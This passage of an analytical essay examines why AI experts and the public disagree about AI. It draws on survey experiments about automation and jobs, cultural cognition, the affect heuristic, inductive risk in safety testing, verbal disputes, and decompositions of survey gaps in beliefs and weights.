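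Respondents, especially Democrats, preferred AI to offshoring even when the price and job changes were the same. Either they cared about the cause itself or they assumed consequences that the scenarios left out, such as profits leaving the country. Both explanations weaken the idea that people particularly resent losing work to machines. Respondents also cared about prices at least as much as jobs, which suggests that the public wouldn't turn down AI's economic benefits to protect employment. But in 2023 few of them can have had much experience of AI's effects on prices or jobs.

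The cause of a job loss can also change what people expect from politicians. Leonardo Baccini and colleagues at McGill University had 3,500 Americans read that 1,000 workers had lost their jobs to automation, offshoring or bankruptcy. Respondents expected a political response to automation and offshoring, but not to bankruptcy. The reason may be fairness, or a belief that a government can do something about automation but very little about a company that has run out of money.

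In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Harvard researchers Friis and Riley specified how well AI performs rather than what happens to jobs. They asked 2,357 US adults about automating samples of occupations from a list of 940, first with AI as it is now, then with an imagined AI that did the job better than humans and at lower cost. The public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with the imagined AI. Respondents found automating another 12% morally repugnant however good the AI was. On a scale from 1 to 7, repugnance averaged 5.91 for clergy and 2.17 for file clerks.

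Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance comes from doubts about AI's performance and will fade as AI improves, but their figures allow a different reading. For 70% of occupations, the public did not at first support automation. That share fell by 28 percentage points, to 42%, when people were asked to imagine a better, cheaper AI. For 12% of occupations, people found automation morally repugnant. For the remaining 30%, which apparently include bakers and nuclear reactor operators, people had no strong moral objection but still did not support full automation. Some of them may not have believed in the imagined AI.

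All the participants in the three experiments were members of the public. The results suggest that people care about more than prices, jobs and performance, but AI experts may well care about those other things too. An engineer who wants machines to write all software may still want a human priest. To find out whether values explain the gap, researchers would need to give the same scenarios to both experts and the public.

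### Values and stakes

Even a perfect scenario would leave one ambiguity, because people may judge the same outcome differently when it would happen to them. The model can show this if we split the value of an outcome into two parts:

$$v_{ik} = g_{ik} + h_{ik}$$

Here $g_{ik}$ is a value in the strict sense, which is how good or bad person $i$ thinks the outcome is for anyone it happens to. The other term, $h_{ik}$, is a stake, which is the amount added because $i$ might be the one affected.

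Suppose Joan, who lives on disability benefit, joins the argument over the benefits system. She agrees with the engineer that wrongful refusals are 10% likely and that a refusal is a −20 for whoever suffers it. But she might suffer it herself, which adds −100. To tell her apart from Tom, ask all three about an identical system in a distant country:

| | Value in general | Extra for own risk | Total at home | Total abroad |
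|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | −20 | 0 | +7 | +7 |
| Tom | −120 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Joan | −20 | −100 | −3 | +7 |

Joan would accept the system for foreigners, while Tom opposes it everywhere. They also want different remedies. A guarantee that payments continue during an appeal might be enough for Joan, but Tom would still object that the state had wrongly refused people.

The surveys offer slight evidence of stakes like Joan's. Friis and Riley did not ask people about their own occupations, and Riley says in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) that people may become less comfortable once more is at stake. That article reports 94% support for using today's AI to assist human workers. When Anthropic asked people about their own jobs, most wanted no AI involvement on most tasks. The questions were worded quite differently, but one would expect a gap this large if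 people apply a stricter standard to their own work.

Evidence on education supports the same conclusion. In Anthropic's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job losses than people who had not gone beyond high school, perhaps because AI is closer to doing their work.

Experts have stakes too, mostly in AI's favour, since far more of them than of the public expect to benefit from it personally. The gap in opinion may therefore come as much from what experts gain as from what the public loses. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told The Atlantic for *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that many Americans doubt they will be among the winners because of their experience of technology over the past 20 years. That doubt concerns their own stake in AI, but it is also a forecast, and a credible plan to share the gains might change it.

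### Forecasts that look like values

Defenders of the missing-information view can make the same reply about much of the evidence on values. In the Elon University survey, 69% of adults said AI would weaken the bonds between people. Asked to choose between two statements about purpose, 64% agreed that "by replacing human beings in most tasks", AI would undermine our sense of purpose and meaning, while the other 36% said it would free people from routine and let them find greater purpose. Both groups want people to have a purpose, but they disagree about how AI will affect it.

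Researchers could help settle that by following people who lost their jobs to AI but kept their income, and checking whether they felt less purpose after a few years. Some evidence on AI use is already more positive than the forecasts. Rainie and Anderson found that 52% of AI chatbot users thought the technology had improved their motivation to learn new skills, and only 5% thought it had worsened it. But we can't learn much about life without work from people who still have jobs.

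A second Elon University survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), came closer to measuring a value. It found that 70% of US workers called paid work very or extremely important to their sense of meaning, and 64% to their identity. *What is Work For?* (2026) also found that in Denmark, India, Britain and the United States, more people consider work important to their identity than do not. So people value work for more than the pay. But they may not value it more than AI experts do, since experts who chose demanding research careers may be at least as attached to their work.

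Judgements of fairness can also depend on facts. In experiments in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, Lee-Whiting, Magistro and their colleagues found that information about the costs and benefits of automation changed how fair people thought a company's decision to automate was. Preferences about government policy stayed relatively fixed. Magistro also divides the respondents in the offshoring study into those who expect AI to help workers and those who expect it to replace them. Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* reports that the first group leans towards retraining and social insurance, and the second towards immigration restrictions and taxes on robots.

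This is good evidence for the reply, but some of the difference in beliefs may itself come from values. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a later article by the same team, which found that beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divisions. If people adopt forecasts that suit their politics, their values are shaping their beliefs.

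The reply also can't cover every objection. Suppose a reliable study found that people who stop working keep their sense of purpose. If someone then dropped her opposition to automation, it had rested on a forecast. Someone else might still object because he thinks a life without useful work is a poorer one, however content the person living it, and no measurement of contentment would change his mind.

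## The case that facts and values cannot be cleanly separated

Both explanations so far treat beliefs and values as separate things, so a good enough survey could measure how much each contributes to the disagreement. Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that the two can be separated so cleanly. People may think a technology is dangerous partly because they dislike what it stands for. Experts may be unable to call a system safe without making a value judgement. Even words such as "harm" and "risk" seem to describe and criticise at the same time.

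### How values shape beliefs

The American law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues use the term cultural cognition for people's tendency to form beliefs about risks that fit their values. They argue that people find it easier to believe that behaviour they admire is good for society than that it is dangerous. They place people on two scales. One runs from individualists, who want people to fend for themselves without interference, to communitarians, who think society should meet everyone's basic needs. The other runs from hierarchs, who accept that rights and duties depend on things like class and sex, to egalitarians, who don't. They expect individualists and hierarchs to tend to play down the risks of a new technology, because admitting them would justify restrictions on business or reflect badly on the people in charge.

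Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), using a technology that most Americans knew almost nothing about. In December 2006 they surveyed 1,862 people online. About 1,500 read only a short, neutral description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs, one on possible benefits, such as new medical treatments and cheaper energy, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits on a scale from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

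If the deficit model were right, the information should have made people more favourable, especially those who had known little. The average hardly moved, but the groups moved apart:

| Group | Average without the information | Average with it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |

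The experiment also illustrates the selection problem in Althaus's method. Among people who didn't get the extra information, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. A simulation based on this gap would have predicted that informing the public would raise support, but the information had no net effect on people who were new to the subject. Those already familiar with nanotechnology also worried less about mad cow disease, private guns and gay marriage, and learning about nanotechnology could hardly have caused that. However, the information was only two paragraphs long, far less than an expert's training, so the result is weak evidence about what years of study would do.

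The shifts were small, at most 0.16 points even for people who combined two of these outlooks, and the split between hierarchs and egalitarians passed only a lenient statistical test. The result also does not clearly show that values change beliefs, because whether risks outweigh benefits depends partly on how much weight a person gives to each. Two readers could finish the paragraphs with identical probabilities in mind and still diverge in their answers, because one cares more about cheap energy and the other about clean air. They would then be like Tom and the engineer. To rule this out, Kahan and colleagues would have had to ask how likely the particles were to make people ill.

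A follow-up experiment comes closer. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes how people read arguments from fictional policy experts. They tended to side with whichever expert seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. When both sides included experts who seemed to share their values, people with different outlooks converged. Ruth may reasonably trust the engineer's reassurance less if he seems to want different things than she does, but then her values affect her probabilities.

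Expertise may not protect people from this. Kahan and others have reported that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively, to defend beliefs they value. The finding is disputed. Ballarini and Sloman said in 2017 that they had failed to replicate it, but Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, replied that their study was too small and that its own replication had succeeded.

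### One feeling behind two answers

Feelings could tie beliefs and values together even more closely. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tried to explain why people who rate something as riskier usually rate it as less beneficial. In reality, risky activities should if anything be more useful than safe ones, since societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Finucane and colleagues proposed that people derive both ratings from an overall good or bad feeling about the thing (its "affect"), a shortcut they called the affect heuristic.

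In their first experiment, 54 Australian students rated 23 things, such as cars and pesticides, for risk and benefit. Some had about five seconds for each answer, which should make them rely more on their feelings. The average correlation between the two ratings was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. The second experiment, with 213 American students, tested cause and effect. Some read a passage that described nuclear power's good safety record but not its benefits. Their average rating of its risk fell from 7.5 to 6.6 out of 10, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.3 to 6.0.

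Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Most of the results held up, but people who read that a technology had few benefits did not come to see it as riskier. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. People might, for example, reason their way to an overall judgment of the technology and report that judgment on whichever scale they get.

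Either way, researchers who ask people to rate AI's risks and benefits separately, as Brauner and colleagues did, may partly be measuring one attitude twice. The simple model of support would then have the order reversed for people who start with their support and work out the probabilities and values only when a pollster asks.

The evidence suggests this happens only sometimes. When a passage in Finucane and colleagues' experiment changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases. In the rest, it didn't change or moved the opposite way. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, an earlier paper by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues on the nanotechnology survey, found that a question about how the technology made people feel predicted their opinions better than anything else. But feelings, knowledge, values and background together explained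 only 29% of the variation in those opinions.

People who study a technology may be better at judging its risks and benefits separately. NNI's *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009) reports a survey of the American public and more than 360 leading nanotechnology researchers. The researchers expected more benefit than the public in every category, but also more risk to health and the environment. Many of the AI scientists in Bao, Calice and Brossard's study likewise saw both high risks and high benefits. If all their answers came from a warm feeling about AI, we would expect them to see low risks.

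### How sure is sure enough?

Experts may need values to do their job at all. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Philosophers call the possibility of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we want far better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no faults.

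Declaring an AI model safe is a good modern example. Testers send the model prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and count how often they succeed. Suppose a share $h$ of all such prompts would produce harm, and the testers draw $n$ of them at random. The chance that they see no harm at all is

$$P(\text{no harm seen}) = (1-h)^n$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses a test of 520 prompts as an illustration. If 1% of prompts would produce harm, a test of that size would come out clean only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence that the true rate is lower. But if the rate is 0.1%, the test would come out clean 59% of the time. The number of clean results needed depends on what the testers want to rule out and how sure they want to be:

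| Rate of harm to rule out | Prompts needed for 95% confidence | Prompts needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

No one can choose a cell of the table by statistics alone, because the choice depends on how bad the harm would be. Testing 299 prompts may be plenty if the harm is a rude joke, but even 4,603 seems too few if it is instructions for a biological weapon.

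In work from 2000 and 2009, the philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to errors that scientists can make long before they reach a conclusion, for instance when they choose a method or classify a borderline observation. In her best-known case, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about how many showed cancer. As *Inductive Risk* explains, she wants individual scientists to weigh the possible consequences of their errors. She allows values to affect how much evidence is enough, but not to replace evidence, so a tester's hope that a model is safe is no reason to believe that it is.

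Safety testers face the same choices. They have to decide whether a vague answer about poisons counts as harmful, and estimate how much a model would help a criminal, often from very uncertain numbers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) discusses handling this uncertainty with cautious assumptions, but warns that too much caution risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. To decide how cautious to be, testers have to judge whether overestimating or underestimating the danger would be worse.

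### Leaving the verdict to others

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. This is useful for AI because a hospital and a maker of greeting cards might use the same model, and no single standard of "safe enough" would suit both.

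Some proposals for AI safety follow a similar division of labour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that developers estimate how often accidents of various sizes would happen, and that society set the level it will tolerate. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would make developers show that risks stay below limits set by a regulator, but how the regulator should choose those limits is a separate question.

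Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, so the same problem arises. This seems to me too hasty, because someone can be fairly sure it will rain without having accepted a further hypothesis about how sure to be. Douglas's point is harder to answer, since a published probability still depends on choices about methods and borderline cases.

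In 2013 the German philosopher Gregor Betz proposed that scientists can get round this by hedging their findings until hardly anyone could reasonably doubt them. Say that 20 of the 520 answers in a test are borderline and the rest are harmless. The tester can report that the model gave no harmful answers on a lenient reading and 20, or 3.8%, on a strict one. Readers can then apply their own standard.

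Hedging works well for one or two such choices, but a real evaluation involves dozens, including which dangers to test for and how hard to try to break the model. A range wide enough to cover every reasonable combination might run from 0.01% to 10%, which would be true but of little use. The tester therefore has to decide when to stop hedging, and that depends partly on whether it would be worse to mislead readers or to tell them nothing. Hedging also can't help with a danger that nobody thought to test for.

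Still, Jeffrey seems to be right about the main point. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* defends both him and Isaac Levi against Douglas. Levi held that value judgements are required only for deciding how to act, not for deciding what to believe. The choices that remain after careful hedging make a probability less precise, but they don't make it a judgement about whether the danger is acceptable. Tom may not share the standard the engineer relies on when he says that the benefits system is safe, but Tom can accept the engineer's estimate of a 10% chance of wrongful refusals and apply his own standard to it.

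### Words that describe and judge

Two people can agree on everything an AI model does and still disagree about whether it is safe, because they may use different standards for "safe." *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which developers infer that a new model is safe because it does at least as well on safety tests as earlier versions that people have used without trouble. A regulator with a fixed limit on risk would call the model safe only if its risk were within that limit.

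Philosophers call words like "cruel" thick terms because they describe an action and condemn it together. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that nobody could work out which acts to call cruel without at least imagining the point of view of someone who condemns them. "Harm" may be similar. If a boy lets a chatbot write all his letters to his grandmother, whether this harms either of them depends on what one thinks letters are for. Researchers could instead ask people how many children will write their own letters in ten years. Everyone would then be answering the same question, though it leaves out much of what troubles people.

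Sometimes a word causes trouble only because people use it in different ways. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers recommends testing for this by banning the word and seeing whether the two sides can still find something to disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they can't, the dispute was only about the word.

Suppose two researchers disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, will arrive by 2030. If they agree on whether an AI system will by then do most office jobs as well as a trained person, and on whether it will be able to learn a new job without its developers' help, they disagree only about what to call AGI. The gap between experts and the public remains even when the question avoids the term. Sacher and colleagues found a wide gap when they asked about a Nobel-level discovery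 instead.

The test is even more useful for "AI risk". Suppose the engineer says the benefits system carries little risk, while Ruth, Tom and a fourth person, Nina, say it carries a lot. They then restate their views without the word "risk". The engineer thinks wrongful refusals are 10% likely and Ruth thinks they are 60% likely, which is a disagreement in belief. Tom accepts the engineer's 10% but thinks a wrongful refusal is far worse than the engineer does. Nina agrees with the engineer about both how likely and how bad wrongful refusals are, and she supports the system. Her dispute with him is verbal, because she calls anything risky if it could go badly wrong.

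Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal suggests that people should drop it. That would be fair to Nina but not to Tom, because an expert who told him he was using "risk" loosely would be dismissing a real objection. Words can also matter in their own right, for instance when a law requires extra checks on "high-risk" systems.

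Tom and the engineer can also ban "harm", "bad" and "unacceptable", but Tom will eventually need some word to say that the state ought not to do this. Chalmers thinks some concepts may be so basic that nobody can restate a dispute about them in simpler terms, and "ought" is a plausible candidate. If "ought" is one of these concepts, the test separates the facts from the values in their dispute rather than showing that they are inseparable.

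### Where separation fails

A belief that someone holds because of her values is still a belief. If Ruth's communitarian outlook led her to put the chance of wrongful refusals at 60%, an audit could still show that she was wrong. What becomes harder is explaining the gap. In the model, her probabilities would depend on both her information $I_i$ and her values:

$$p_{ik} = f_k(I_i, v_i)$$

People given the same information would then still assign different probabilities. A survey could correctly record that Ruth and the engineer hold different beliefs, but a researcher could still be wrong to conclude that Ruth merely lacks information.

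When an expert says only that "this model is safe", facts and values cannot be separated, because the verdict includes a standard for acceptable risk. Separating them is difficult but possible when the expert gives a probability. Thick words, which describe and evaluate at once, cause a similar problem. Careful wording can reduce it, but some objections may lose part of their meaning when restated in neutral terms.

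A person may have only a general feeling about AI, with no view on how likely its effects are or how much each would matter. This is the one case where there may be no factual and value judgments to separate. A pollster could still get her to give a probability and a rating. Her answers would look just like those of someone who had thought about both, unless the pollster did what Finucane and colleagues did and gave her information about one to see whether her answer about the other changed.

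## Splitting the gap into beliefs and weights

When a survey asks people both how they rate AI's effects and how they feel about AI overall, researchers can estimate how much of the gap in overall feelings between two groups comes from different ratings and how much from giving those ratings different weight. The usual method is the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Suppose the men at a company earn more than the women. The men may have more years of experience, or the company may pay them more for each year of it. The decomposition estimates how much of the pay gap each of these accounts for. The American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a version in 1955 to compare rates, such as death rates, between populations. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately applied the idea to wages.

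### How the calculation works

Let $V$ be a person's overall view of AI, $r$ how risky the person rates it and $b$ how beneficial. For each group, a regression finds the equation that best fits the answers:

$$V = a + \beta r + \gamma b$$

Here $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the weights on risk and benefit. The baseline, $a$, is the view that the equation predicts for someone who rates both at zero. With $E$ for experts, $P$ for the public and bars for averages, the gap is

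$$\bar V_E-\bar V_P=\underbrace{\beta_P(\bar r_E-\bar r_P)+\gamma_P(\bar b_E-\bar b_P)}_{\text{different ratings}}+\underbrace{(a_E-a_P)+(\beta_E-\beta_P)\,\bar r_E+(\gamma_E-\gamma_P)\,\bar b_E}_{\text{different weights}}$$

The ratings part is how far the public's average view would move if the public adopted the experts' ratings but kept its own weights. The weights part is the rest of the gap, including any difference in baselines.

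We could also calculate the ratings part using the experts' weights, and the answer may be very different. In the benefits system example, suppose another citizen, Sam, thinks wrongful refusals are 60% likely and values them at −120. Wrongful refusals then contribute −72 to his total and −2 to the engineer's, a gap of 70 points. An audit that lowered Sam's estimate to 10% would remove 60 of those points. If Sam had first adopted the engineer's values, the same audit would remove only 10. Both figures are correct because Sam's beliefs and values magnify each other's effects, so it is best to report both.

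### Seventy-one possible futures

Brauner and colleagues collected the right kind of data for this. They surveyed 1,100 people in Germany, recruited to roughly match the population, and 119 academics with at least basic knowledge of AI and more than a year's experience in the field. Each person read 15 short scenarios, chosen at random from a set of 71, about what AI might do within ten years, such as carrying out medical diagnoses or destroying many jobs. They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally and how useful it was. They also rated how positive or negative it would be, assuming it came true. The averages, on a scale from −100 to +100, were:

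| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and their overall view was 15.7 points more favourable. Even the experts' overall view was slightly negative, but the list includes scenarios such as AI destroying humanity, so the differences between the groups are more informative than either group's ratings alone.

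Brauner and colleagues then used regression to estimate the weights. The weight on risk was −0.195 for experts and −0.361 for the public. Experts who rated AI ten points riskier tended to value it 2.0 points less, while members of the public who did so tended to value it 3.6 points less. The weights on benefit were closer, at 0.623 for experts and 0.703 for the public. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks for experts and about twice as much for the public.

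Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts and the public differ both in their ratings and in how they weigh risks against benefits. The public's greater sensitivity to risk may therefore explain part of the gap in overall value.

### Dividing the 15.7 points

Brauner and colleagues did not publish a decomposition of the gap, so the figures below are a new calculation from their averages and weights. For example, using the public's weights, the experts' lower risk ratings account for (19.3 − 34.7) × −0.361 = 5.6 points of the gap.

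| Source of the gap | At the public's weights | At the experts' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' lower risk ratings | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Experts' higher benefit ratings | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Different weights and baselines | −4.3 | −0.1 |
| Total | 15.7 | 15.7 |

The difference in ratings accounts for about 20 points using the public's weights and about 16 using the experts', which is the whole gap or slightly more. The difference in weights, including the baselines, does not widen the average gap. If the public had the experts' ratings but kept its own weights, its average view would be about 0, a little more favourable than the experts' −4. If the experts had the public's ratings but kept their own weights, their average view would fall to about −20, almost the same as the public's.

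Most of the gap between experts and the public comes from their views of AI's benefits. Surveys by Pew and by O'Donovan and colleagues also found more disagreement about benefits than about dangers.

Brauner and colleagues also ran the regression across scenarios instead of people, to test whether each group placed less value on the scenarios it considered riskier. The two groups' weights on risk were then almost the same (−0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public), which casts some doubt on the idea that experts care less about risk. With these weights in the decomposition, the ratings account for 22 to 24 points, so it still seems that different weights do not widen the gap.

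The groups also agreed about which developments would be better or worse. Across the 71 scenarios, their average ratings correlated at 0.86 for overall value and 0.73 for likelihood. On the face of it, all this suggests that experts and the public want similar things but disagree about what is likely to happen.

### What the ratings measure

That conclusion would follow only if the ratings of risk and benefit were beliefs, but they are partly value judgements. Calling something useful usually implies that its purpose is worth having. The public's average benefit rating for AI creating valuable works of art was −38, compared with +4 for experts. A person who calls such art useless may not be predicting anything, but may simply think that art made by a machine has no point. In the decomposition, that opinion would count as a different rating rather than a different weight.

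The answers on particular scenarios show how much can go into a rating. In each cell, the experts' average comes first and the public's second:

| Within ten years, AI ... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −76 / −29 | −81 / −43 |
| helps us to have better relationships | 0 / −46 | −31 / 33 | 26 / −34 | 6 / −32 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47 / 30 | 13 / 46 | 55 / 6 | 39 / −15 |
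| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 13 / −14 | 3 / −34 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | 71 / 55 | 62 / 46 | −1 / 4 | −51 / −22 |
| divides society | 44 / 42 | 58 / 47 | −53 / −23 | −78 / −40 |

An AI that destroyed humanity would kill every respondent, so anyone who took that scenario as given should have rated the personal risk at 100. The experts' average was 31, far below the 74 they gave to an AI that knows everything about them. They were presumably allowing for how unlikely they thought extinction was, which means the rating combines a probability with a judgement of how bad the outcome would be.

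The ratings for better relationships are stranger, because the public rated the scenario as useless and negative even though AI helps in it. The public also gave a slightly negative value (−10) to AI increasing the wealth of many people. Few Germans can be against better relationships or more wealth. Some probably didn't believe the scenarios, and the public thought both developments unlikely. Others may have disliked the idea of needing AI's help to get on with their families. The first reason is a belief and the second a value, but both lower the ratings in the same way.

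People may also have answered from a general feeling about AI, as the affect heuristic predicts. Each respondent gave 75 ratings, and half the public finished the survey in under ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they captured quick emotional reactions more than careful judgements. High risk ratings went with low benefit ratings much more strongly among the public (a correlation of −0.64) than among experts (−0.30). Together, the two ratings explained 82% of the variation in the public's ratings of overall value, compared with 55% for experts. If one feeling produced all three of the public's ratings, risk and benefit would predict overall value largely because all three ratings reflect that feeling.

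Answers to the risk question could also reflect personal stakes, since it asked about risk to the respondent. Experts rated the risk of AI threatening their professional future at −13, while the public rated it at +15. Brauner and colleagues also asked about risk to society, but dropped that question from the analysis because the answers were so closely correlated with those about personal risk. Perhaps respondents did not distinguish much between the two.

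### Baselines and samples

The baselines are another reason for caution. In the regression on people, the baseline was −10.1 for experts and −3.6 for the public, so an expert who rated AI as neutral on both risk and benefit would still view it somewhat negatively. The negative baselines may reflect concerns that neither rating captured, or a straight line may fit the answers poorly.

Without the baselines, the different weights would widen the gap by 2 points when calculated at the experts' ratings and by 6 points at the public's. The difference in baselines narrows the gap by 6.5 points, so the weights and baselines together do not widen it.

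Separating the weights from the baselines doesn't help, because the contribution of each depends on where the scale has its zero. At the experts' ratings, the different weights on risk favour the experts by about 3 points. If Brauner and colleagues had scored risk from 0 to 200 instead of from −100 to +100, the same answers would have made the weights' contribution about 20 points, and the baselines would have taken away about 23 points instead of 6.5. Only the sum of the two stays the same. The decomposition can therefore suggest that different weights and baselines together don't widen the gap, but it gives no evidence that the public's greater weight on risk has no effect.

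The expert sample is another weakness. Brauner and colleagues started with their own academic contacts and with authors and speakers whose email addresses they could find, and encouraged them to forward the invitation. They contacted about 450 researchers. Of the 119 in the final sample, 77 were from Germany and 93 were men. In Pew's data, male experts were much more positive about AI than female experts. More than half of Brauner's sample said they had basic knowledge or were well informed, rather than calling themselves experts.

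The weights are also uncertain because the sample is so small. Given the published margin of error, the experts' weight on benefit could easily be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.76. The 12.8 points attributed to their higher benefit ratings could therefore be anywhere from about 10 to 16.

### Where the average misleads

An average over 71 scenarios can hide disagreements that run in opposite directions. Experts viewed 19 of the scenarios more negatively than the public. They disliked AI supervising people's behaviour in public and AI dividing society much more than the public did. Experts even gave AI preventing crimes a slightly negative value (−3), while the public gave it a positive one (+12), although experts thought it more likely and more useful than the public did. They may have been thinking of the surveillance it would require. These answers are evidence against the idea that experts are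 enthusiasts who discount every risk.

Job losses are the opposite case. Experts and the public gave similar ratings for how likely AI was to destroy many jobs and how risky this would be for them. Yet the experts' overall view was slightly positive and the public's clearly negative, a gap of 36 points. Using the public's weights, differences in the ratings account for only about 20 of those points. The other 16 could reflect a difference in how the two groups value work, or in what they believe happens next. Experts may, for example, expect new jobs or shorter hours to follow.

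Still, only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so chance could easily produce a discrepancy of that size. The average gap is more reliable than the gap for any single scenario, but individual scenarios may matter more for policy, because governments regulate particular uses of AI. Someone deciding whether AI may choose medical treatments would learn little from an average that also covers scenarios such as AI becoming humorous.

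### The gap in economic expectations

Sacher and colleagues asked about beliefs more directly, in a survey on five topics: what AI will be able to do, how widely employers will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and whether workers who lose their jobs will find new ones. Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language summary, describes the survey method. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff mostly the same questions.

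The survey listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. They disagreed about how far it would get by 2030, and about how much time it already saves:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
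| Average share of their own work that workers expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less (for US adults, only those who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |

More than a third of adults expect AI to match the best scientists within four years, and that share had risen to 44% when Morning Consult asked again in September. The public's figures exclude people who answered "don't know", who were 12% to 21% of respondents depending on the question. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

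The link between expecting more automation of one's own work and expecting higher unemployment was very similar among staff and the public. The two groups therefore gave similar weight to the automation of their own jobs when they predicted unemployment, but they expected very different amounts of automation from AI. Park reports that Sacher and colleagues infer that the groups probably don't have different theories of how the labour market works, and think they have had different experiences of what AI can do.

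This interpretation seems right but incomplete, because different experience isn't the same as missing information. An Anthropic programmer who finishes a day's work in two hours with AI may be right about programming, and a care worker who finds that AI saves her ten minutes of paperwork may be equally right about care work. Either would forecast the whole economy poorly if they assumed that other jobs were like their own. The staff and the public may each lack some of what the other knows.

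### Turning the answers into growth forecasts

Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to calculate the growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) that each person's answers implied for 2030, rather than relying on people's own guesses about growth. The median was 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for staff.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, in which productivity rises as AI takes over more cognitive work, and the workers it displaces have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the "extreme" scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The typical staff member's answers therefore imply even faster growth than the extreme scenario.

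The appendix to the survey report breaks down the gap of nearly 12 points between the two medians for growth. Beliefs about how much time AI saves in ordinary work contribute the most, more than the striking disagreement over Nobel-level discoveries.

Unlike the breakdown of Brauner and colleagues' data, this one uses the same model to convert everyone's answers into a growth forecast, so two people who gave the same answers would always get the same forecast. The method therefore can't attribute any of the gap to different weights. It can show which beliefs matter most, but not whether beliefs matter more than values.

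A person may also accept all the staff's expectations about AI but reject the model. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which is much closer to the public's figure than to that of Anthropic's staff. If they are right, the people who know most about AI could correctly predict its abilities and still be badly wrong about the economy.

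### Expecting more without wanting it more

None of the five topics in Sacher and colleagues' survey covered how good or bad people would consider the outcomes. An employee who expects 17% growth with high unemployment might be pleased about the growth or alarmed by the unemployment. Higher expectations alone can't explain why experts are more hopeful, because the staff's beliefs give them more reason to worry about jobs than the public has.

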